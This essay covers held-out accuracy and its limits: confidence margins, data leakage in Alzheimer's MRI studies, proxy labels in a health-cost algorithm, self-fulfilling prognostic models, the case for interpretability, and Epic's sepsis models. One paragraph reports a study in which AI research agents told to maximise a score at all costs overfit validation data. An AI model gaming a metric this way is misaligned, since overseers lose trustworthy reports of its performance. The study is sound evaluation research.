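# Held-Out Accuracy, Real-World Performance and the Case for Interpretable Classifiers

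## What held-out accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of cases it predicts correctly in a set with known answers that they kept out of training. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that this score leaves out much of what people need from a system. They argued that interpretability, which means that people can follow how a system reaches its outputs, can expose some of what is missing. Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019 and argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, rather than unreadable ones with explanations added afterwards.

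*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) describes several programs trained to detect Alzheimer's disease, using MRI scans of 100 patients and 100 healthy people. Each scan is a case, and its diagnosis is its label. In the simplest arrangement, developers give a learning algorithm some of the scans with their labels. These scans are the training set, and the algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The result is a trained model. The developers then run the model on the remaining scans, called the test set, and count how many of its outputs match the labels.

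Researchers hold cases back because a perfect score on the training set is easy to get and doesn't show how well a classifier will do on new cases. A program that stores every training scan and looks up the diagnosis will make no errors on those scans, but Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* points out that it may have to guess at random on the next patient. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

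### The estimate and its margin

Nobody cares much about the test patients as such, since their diagnoses are already known. The quantity of interest is the model's error rate over the whole population from which the cases came. Write f for the model, X for a case drawn at random from that population and Y for its correct label. The true risk is the probability of a wrong answer:

R = P(f(X) ≠ Y)

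Measuring the population error rate R would require examining everyone. The held-out error r is the number of mistakes on the test set divided by the number of test cases, n. It estimates R just as the average height of a sample estimates the average height of a country's people. Held-out accuracy is 1 − r.

The estimate is sound under three conditions. The test cases must be independent draws, so that the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. They must come from the same distribution (the same mix of cases, with the same relation between case and label) as the population that R describes. And nobody can have used the test set to choose the model.

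Where these conditions hold, an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the estimate can stray:

P(|r − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a 95% confidence margin of t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The range for the true accuracy is therefore 93.6% to 96.4%, and a range calculated this way misses the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty.

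The more familiar normal approximation gives a narrower margin. The standard deviation of r is √(R(1 − R)/n). Substituting the observed error rate of 0.05 for R gives 0.0022, so a margin of 1.96 standard deviations is about 0.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin because it holds for any error rate and any sample size, so it must allow for the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. The approximation uses the observed error rate instead. With 500 errors it is reliable enough, and most analysts would quote it.

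The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Dive into Deep Learning notes that thousands of papers a year present improvements of one percentage point or less as important, on test sets whose margin of error can be about that size.

This margin covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which cases landed in the test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) shows that accuracy on new data can fall by much more than sampling error would explain. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. The team built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same source, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Chance alone could move a score on it by about one point, but accuracy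 fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. The team attributes this to the new images being slightly harder, because small differences in how people select images change the distribution. The margin on the old score was correct, but it applied only to further images chosen in the old way.

The margin can also be far too narrow when the cases are not independent. *MalariaNet*, a June 2026 paper on detecting malaria under the microscope, describes a public collection of 27,558 cell images taken from about 200 patient slides. Suppose a developer sets aside 40 slides, with about 5,500 cells, for testing. If the cells were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.8 points. If the model got either all the cells on a slide right or all of them wrong, there would be only 40 independent results, and the margin would be about 21 points. The true margin is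 somewhere between these two figures and can't be calculated from the number of cells alone.

### Counting the kinds of error

Accuracy treats every mistake alike, which is rarely how a clinic sees them. Suppose the 10,000 test cases are people in a screening programme, and 300 of them, or 3%, have the disease. A model with 95% accuracy might produce these counts:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
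|---|---|---|---|
| Model output positive | 240 | 440 | 680 |
| Model output negative | 60 | 9,260 | 9,320 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears, here 9,260 of 9,700, or 95.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here only 240 of 680, or 35%, so almost two out of three people who test positive do not have the disease. The sensitivity is much less certain than the accuracy because it is based on 300 cases instead of 10,000. Its margin of error is about 4.5 points by the normal approximation.

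A single line of code that outputs "no disease" for everyone would be right about all 9,700 healthy people, so its accuracy would be 97%, two percentage points higher than the real model's. Its sensitivity would be zero, meaning it would never find a patient, so it would be useless for screening despite its higher accuracy.

These figures change with the share of positive cases, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the model in the table were used in a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, its positive predictive value would rise from 35% to about 95%, while its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 88%. Without the share of positive cases, an accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing figures from different hospitals is even harder.

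One common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on that share. Most classifiers compute a number for each case, such as an estimated probability of disease, and developers choose a threshold above which the output counts as positive. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When only the yes-or-no outputs in the table are available, the AUROC can be calculated from the 300 × 9,700 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy person. In 76.4% of them the model flags the sick person and clears the healthy one, in 0.9% it does the reverse, and in the remaining 22.7% it gives both the same output. Adding half the ties to the 76.4% gives an AUROC of 0.88. The program that always outputs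 "no disease" ties on every pair and scores 0.5, no better than chance. But since AUROC ignores both the threshold and how common the disease is, a clinic can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

### How a score comes out too high

Faults in the test set affect all of these measures. The most common fault is leakage, in which training uses information that would not be available for a new case. The Alzheimer's experiment shows how large the effect can be. An MRI scan is a stack of flat images called slices. A number of published studies pooled all their subjects' slices and split them at random, which put slices of the same brain in both the training and test sets. Yagis and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks with this kind of split and again with each person's slices kept together. One network scored 97% with the random split and 66% when each person's slices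 were kept together.

They then gave each person a random diagnosis, so there was nothing about the disease to learn. When all of a person's slices were in the same set, either training or test, accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. When a person's slices could be in both sets, it was about 95%. This is probably because slices of one brain look very similar, so a network can match a test slice to a person in the training set and return that person's label.

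Published results show the pattern this experiment would predict. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies. Those that confirmed a split by person reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, and those at high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. The studies also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Practice seems to be improving. Two of only three studies from 2016–2019 were at high risk, compared with 9.5% of those from 2022–2023. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, an April 2026 review, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk. Dental imaging looks worse. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, from August 2026, found that only four of sixteen publications confirmed a split by patient.

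Leakage can be much harder to spot than this. A developer may rescale the data or select features using the whole dataset before splitting it, or include a feature that is a proxy for the outcome. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, included 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list covers only known cases, so it doesn't show how common leakage is across science.

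A test set can also become less reliable when developers repeatedly test a model, look at the score and change something. If they fix the list of k models beforehand, the margin grows only a little, because ln(2k/0.05) replaces ln(2/0.05) in its formula. With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, it grows from 1.4 points to 2.3. That correction fails once each new model depends on earlier scores, because the model is then partly fitted to the test set.

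In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated how using held-out data to choose a classifier's attributes can inflate its held-out accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. Its held-out accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new cases.

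In practice, reusing a test set has done much less harm than this suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where the final ranking used a separate test set only once. It found little evidence of substantial harm from reuse. On Recht and colleagues' new images, the models kept almost the same order, and the more accurate ones tended to lose less accuracy. These were generally the later models, which had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so reuse is an unlikely cause of the drop.

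AI agents that do machine-learning research also overfit little to held-out cases unless they are told to maximise the score at all costs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents search for good models on eight datasets, with repeated feedback from a validation set (held-out cases for comparing candidates). A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token summary of the strategy, without access to the validation cases, so the gains could hardly have depended on quirks of those cases. When the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reuse seems to do most harm when the search draws directly on the held-out cases, as it did in this second experiment and in the simulation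 with noise.

### What the score leaves open

Even if a developer avoids these problems and reports 95% accuracy on a large, clean test set, along with the sensitivity and the share of positive cases, the accuracy figure is still calculated only from predictions and labels. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* finds the same limit in most common evaluation metrics.

The label a classifier is tested on may not be the right target. A scan's label records a diagnosis, but the doctor may need to know which patients will get worse or whom a drug would help. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in automated driving, where a count of reported crashes can be accurate and still fail to measure how safely a system drives.

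The margin applies to patients drawn in the same way as the test patients. A hospital with different scanners or an older population may have a different mix of cases, which researchers call distribution shift.

Many different models can have the same held-out accuracy, so the score doesn't show which of them training produced. Two networks can both reach 95% while relying on different features of the scan. If they then behave differently in use, this is called underspecification.

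## The argument from an incomplete problem statement

Held-out accuracy compares predictions with labels, so it covers a requirement only if the labels express it. Many requirements are hard to express that way. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car has to be safe, or every hidden factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use examples like these to introduce their case for interpretability, which they define as the ability to explain a system, or present it, in terms a person can understand. Their argument has four premises:

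1. People want other things from a system besides accurate predictions, such as safety and freedom from discrimination.
2. Nobody can fully quantify many of these requirements.
3. A score can't show that a system meets a requirement which the score does not encode.
4. If people can see a system's reasoning, they can check whether it is sound with respect to those requirements.

They conclude that people need an explanation of a system when its problem statement leaves out something they care about.

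### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim call such a gap in the problem statement "incompleteness" and distinguish it from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is a missile's position, estimated from several sensors. Engineers can calculate the estimate's likely error and allow for it. Small datasets and poor sensors cause the same kind of error in machine learning. Incompleteness causes errors of unknown size, because nothing in the problem statement measures them.

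The margin of error on a test score is a form of uncertainty, and a larger test set reduces it. But if the labels record the wrong thing, adding cases only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The paper describes five situations in which a problem statement is incomplete. Scientists want knowledge from a model, but nobody has a complete formal definition of knowledge, so they ask for explanations they can learn from. In safety work, engineers can't test a complex system on every input or flag every dangerous output in advance. Fairness may be too abstract to write into a system in full, and a developer who protects certain groups can still miss a bias nobody had anticipated. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, picked up gender bias from their training text, and people noticed it only afterwards.

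An objective can also be a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking their medicine. Finally, two goals may conflict, such as privacy and accurate prediction. Even if both are exactly defined, people may not know how much of one they must give up to get more of the other.

The argument applies least well to trade-offs. In these cases, the problem statement is incomplete partly because nobody has decided how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and explaining how a model scores a loan application does not settle that. A graph of accuracy at different levels of privacy would be more useful.

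### Systems that need no explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use well enough to trust the system, even an imperfect one. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

Aircraft collision avoidance is a surprising example of a system that needs no explanation. An error could kill hundreds of people, so only the exemption for well-studied problems can apply. But the same paper says that nobody can completely test a complex system for safety. The exemption must therefore mean that a good record in service can justify trust without complete testing or an explanation. Elsewhere the paper cites collision avoidance systems as its example of systems that users trust. All three of the paper's examples also compute their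 outputs without human intervention, but that can't be the reason they are exempt, since a fully automatic loan system would then qualify too.

This is a large concession, because it accepts that for at least one system on which lives depend, evidence of performance can serve the purpose that the argument assigns to explanation. The concession is reasonable for aircraft because a collision is unmistakable and is what people want to prevent, so a record of collisions measures the right outcome. A long record is much less reassuring when it measures something other than the outcome people care about.

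### From a demand to a gap

While Doshi-Velez and Kim reason from a gap in the problem statement to a need for explanations, Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* infers the gap from the fact that people ask for explanations. If people already have a model's predictions and the correct labels and still want an interpretation, they presumably care about something that no metric based on those two captures. Lipton's example is a hiring algorithm that should serve productivity, ethics and legality together. If developers could write ethics and legality as a mathematical function, they could add it to the training objective and would not need an interpretation for that purpose.

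The inference is plausible but not certain. Lipton points out that people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it serves no obvious purpose. In that case, their request isn't evidence that the metric is flawed. It helps to ask what the person wants to know. Someone might trust a crime-forecasting model to be accurate and still worry about racial bias in its training data, or about how its forecasts affect how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions both worries. Medical researchers have examined both kinds of problem in detail, the first in a working system and the second mostly in theory.

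### Health cost in place of health need

American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are used on about 200 million people a year.

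The team had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient was above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This is a proxy label, one that stands in for what people care about. The scores looked fair when judged on cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the 97th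 percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The two results fit together because Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests several reasons, including barriers to care that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost correctly will underestimate these patients' needs.

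To measure the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict, so the increase is better read as a measure of the problem than as an estimate of what a better model would achieve.

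The team also trained three models of its own, changing only the label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
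| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. A developer who judged all three by cost would choose the first, and one who judged them by chronic conditions would choose the third. The share of Black patients is nearly twice as high under one of these two models as under the other. The held-out data can't show which choice is right, because that depends on what the programme is for.

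The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost. This required no other change to the training and reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

These results strongly support the premise that a good score doesn't guarantee anything the score doesn't measure. They also show a weakness in the exemption for well-studied problems. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The problem was therefore well studied by the industry's own standard, but that standard used the wrong target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly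 argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and approved the model.

The case gives much less support to interpretability as the remedy. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with a second set of outcomes. To explain it, they needed to know which label the manufacturer had used, but not how the software turned claims into a score. Suppose the model had been a short formula that anyone could read. It might have given points for past spending and certain diagnoses, all sensible predictors of cost, and race would not have appeared in it. A careful reader might have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict, but someone who knew only the label could have asked the same question.

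Human review did not correct much of the bias either. Doctors saw background information about each patient as well as the score, so they had some opportunity to notice who was sicker. Yet 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Even a label that records the right outcome can mislead when people act on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It trains a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, to predict who will be alive after six months. The model uses tumour growth rate and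 correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good predicted outcome.

Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital has therefore stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped, while continuing to give it to patients who didn't benefit. More patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months, as the model predicted, so its predictions look more accurate than before.

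Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 would survive with it and 20 without it. The model predicts that the slow group will live and the fast group will die.

| Who has radiotherapy | Slow group alive | Fast group alive | Total alive | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
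| Everyone (old policy) | 70 | 40 | 110 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Slow group only (model's policy) | 70 | 20 | 90 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Fast group only | 70 | 40 | 110 | 65% | 0.65 |

Under the old policy, the model correctly predicts 70 survivals in the slow group and 60 deaths in the fast group, or 130 outcomes out of 200. Under the new policy, it correctly predicts 70 survivals and 80 deaths, or 150 outcomes, so its accuracy rises ten points only because 20 more patients die.

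When a model divides patients into only two groups, the AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix. If survival counts as the positive outcome, sensitivity rises from 70/110 to 70/90 and specificity from 60/90 to 80/110, so the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

Treating only the fast group is the best of the three policies. It spares 100 people the side effects without causing any deaths, yet the model scores ten points lower under this policy than under the harmful one.

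Conversely, a model can help patients and then look worse. Suppose nobody has been getting a medicine that prevents heart attacks. A model classifies 100 patients as high-risk, of whom 40 would have a heart attack, and 100 as low-risk, of whom 10 would. Doctors give the medicine to the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall from 40 to 20. The total falls from 50 to 30, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the treatment has narrowed the difference between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw the model even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

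Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 40% chance of some outcome, 40% have that outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no useful difference to treatment. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. The model would fail this check in both of my examples, because it gives one group a 40% chance of the outcome and only 20% have it after deployment. But the outcome is survival in the cancer example, so the drop means 20 more deaths, while in the heart example it means 20 fewer heart attacks.

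The proofs cover a simple setting: one yes-or-no feature, a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. In this setting, three facts are enough to tell harm from benefit: whether the predicted outcome is a good one, which policy the hospital followed before, and whether the AUROC went up or down. In simulations, harmful deployments sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. These results don't show how often such harm occurs in real hospitals, but the conditions for it are not unusual. Doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who have a poor outlook.

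*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the problem could persist for years. ECMO is a scarce therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. Suppose a hospital refuses it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If that rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. ECMO might improve enough to help them, but the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can obstruct learning even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still can't show whether the prediction was right about treated patients.

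Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that compares the outcomes of patients whose caregivers have access to the model with those of patients whose caregivers do not. An explanation of the model would not replace this trial. The radiotherapy model has a single input and is about as readable as a model can be, and its predictions from that input are correct, but it contains no information about how each kind of tumour responds to treatment.

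Readability could still help, but only if the reader has the medical knowledge to spot the problem. A cancer specialist who saw that the model relied on growth rate might remember that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy and object to the policy, much as a doctor might object to a pneumonia model that rates patients with asthma as lower-risk.

### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone disputes that people want more than accuracy. The premise that their other requirements can't be fully quantified is more doubtful. Doshi-Velez and Kim qualify it themselves, noting that researchers have formalised some kinds of fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both has flourished without interpretability.

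Differential privacy is a good example. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A mathematician can prove that a procedure meets this condition without understanding how the resulting model reaches its predictions.

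Several definitions of fairness use only a model's outputs and some facts about the people concerned. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus compare the most popular ones in a 2020 article, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Demographic parity requires a model to give different groups the same predictions on average. American employment guidance uses a looser version, the 80% rule. If 25% of the most successful group get offers, at least 20% of every other group should too. In lending, equality of opportunity requires a lender to approve the same percentage of disabled and non-disabled people among those who would repay.

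Each definition leaves something out. Kusner and Loftus point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay a loan, and equality of opportunity doesn't account for that unfairness. Another definition, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar predictions, but somebody has to decide who counts as similar. Obermeyer and colleagues note that a model can't satisfy all the common definitions at once. Their case also shows that the choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of definition, since the same scores were well calibrated across race for cost and badly calibrated for health. Formal definitions therefore reduce incompleteness without removing it, because people still have to choose a definition and an outcome.

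The premise is correct that one score can't certify what it leaves out, but a developer can add a second score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, lists three tools for holding AI systems to account: explanation, empirical evidence about a system's overall performance, and theoretical guarantees. The paper calls guarantees the gold standard where people can fully formalise both the problem and the solution, but adds that in most cases they can't. It also says that some subtle errors and some discrimination may show up only in aggregate, so statistics are the only possible evidence of them. For example, an explanation of one patient's risk score would not reveal that Black patients are sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

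The argument depends mostly on its remaining premise, that people can check a visible line of reasoning. Even a competent reader's check can fail, because the explanation may be unreliable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that popular explanation methods do not address well-defined problems and systematically assign importance to features that have no statistical relation to the prediction target. If so, these methods also have an incomplete problem statement.

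Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, defend a qualified version of the premise. They see a role for interpretability where the standard for judging a model is unknown or poorly defined, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim mean by incompleteness, but they require its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of their examples is a program that translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose researchers find a unit inside the program that is active whenever it chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the program infers gender from profession, which would be a bias, but if it represents "male", the program may only be registering a gender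 that the text states. The researchers have to test their interpretation on sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors before they can use it to evaluate the program.

Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that interpretability is the best response to incompleteness. Doshi-Velez and Kim say only that explanations are one way to make the effects of a gap visible. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* names two others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the computations inside neural networks, quotes Krishnan's 2020 objection that a focus on interpretability ends up "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". The survey advises comparing interpretability with the alternatives wherever safety is at stake.

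The best reason to expect interpretability to add something to testing is that people usually have to suspect a problem before they test for it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared health across racial groups because they already thought the scores might be biased. A person reading a model might find a fault that nobody had thought to test for, such as a rule that makes no medical sense. That would be an advantage, but it depends on how often readers notice such faults. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat this as a question for experiments, ideally ones in which the intended users do their real task.

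## When the cases met in use differ from the test cases

When a hospital's patients, equipment or practices differ from those the test set came from, how much a model's accuracy changes depends on what the differences are.

As before, X is a case as the model receives it and Y is its correct label. The probability of meeting a particular case with a particular label breaks down in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

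P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Researchers name the main kinds of distribution shift after what changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested models on breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so the images looked different, but what counted as a tumour had not changed.

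In label shift, the share of positive cases, P(Y), changes, while the cases with each label look the same as before. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four American health systems. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of patient visits at one system and 6.4% at another.

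In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input may need a different label. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a model whose developers had used lactic acid levels to decide which patients had sepsis. The test instead used Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis as suspected infection together with failing organs. A patient with the same readings could count as septic under one definition but not the other.

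Real shifts are rarely of a single kind. Label shift alone changes P(Y | X). If sepsis becomes more common and septic patients look the same as before, a patient with a given fever is more likely to be septic.

### The same model with more or fewer positive cases

Under pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same but positive predictive value changes, as in the earlier screening example. If p is the share of positive cases,

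positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Wong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94 for a sepsis model at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At 3.5% prevalence, 35 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model flags 21 of them, along with 58 of the other 965, so its positive predictive value is 21/79, or about 0.27, and nurses would see almost three false alarms for every correct alert. On a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, the model would flag 120 of 200 septic patients and 48 of the other 800. Its positive predictive value would then be 0.71, with fewer than one false alarm for every two correct alerts.

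Wong and colleagues measured a positive predictive value of 0.25 at Emory. Rounding could explain the difference, since a specificity of 0.936 would give 0.25. When a condition is rare, nearly everyone tested doesn't have it and could trigger a false alarm, so a tiny change in specificity can greatly change the positive predictive value.

### The Epic sepsis models

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals set the software to alert staff when a score passed a threshold.

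Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two lowest figures came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did.

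The alerts did no better in two county emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis within six hours, and sensitivity over that period was 14.7%. Half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis during their stay got the alert after the sepsis had begun.

Wong and colleagues suspect several causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as predictors. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. In past records such an order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well, so a model can score well by using the doctor's suspicion. But an alert based on the order gives the doctor no new information. This resembles leakage, except that the information is available when the model runs.

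One way to test this explanation is to discard every score computed after the doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Wong and colleagues report that the original model did not maintain even moderate performance with those scores removed. This fits the antibiotics explanation but doesn't prove it, since patients may also be harder to tell apart early on.

Differing definitions of sepsis may also have lowered accuracy, because a model trained on one definition and tested on another can do worse even in the hospital where it was developed. Ostermayer and colleagues also point to their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than average, and so probably differed from the patients Epic had used. Definitions, patients and medical habits all differed, so we can't tell from these studies how much each contributed.

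The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which computes its score from a weighted sum of inputs. People can often follow such a model, but this one was proprietary. Even without knowing the weights, a doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs might well have asked what the alert would add. As with the health-cost software, one fact about the design would have been enough to raise the question.

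Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, setting the threshold at each system to give a sensitivity of 0.60.

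| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

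These AUROCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for this version. The old model, running silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site.

The differences between sites are still large. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer septic patients than with its own threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, its positive predictive value would have been about 0.51.

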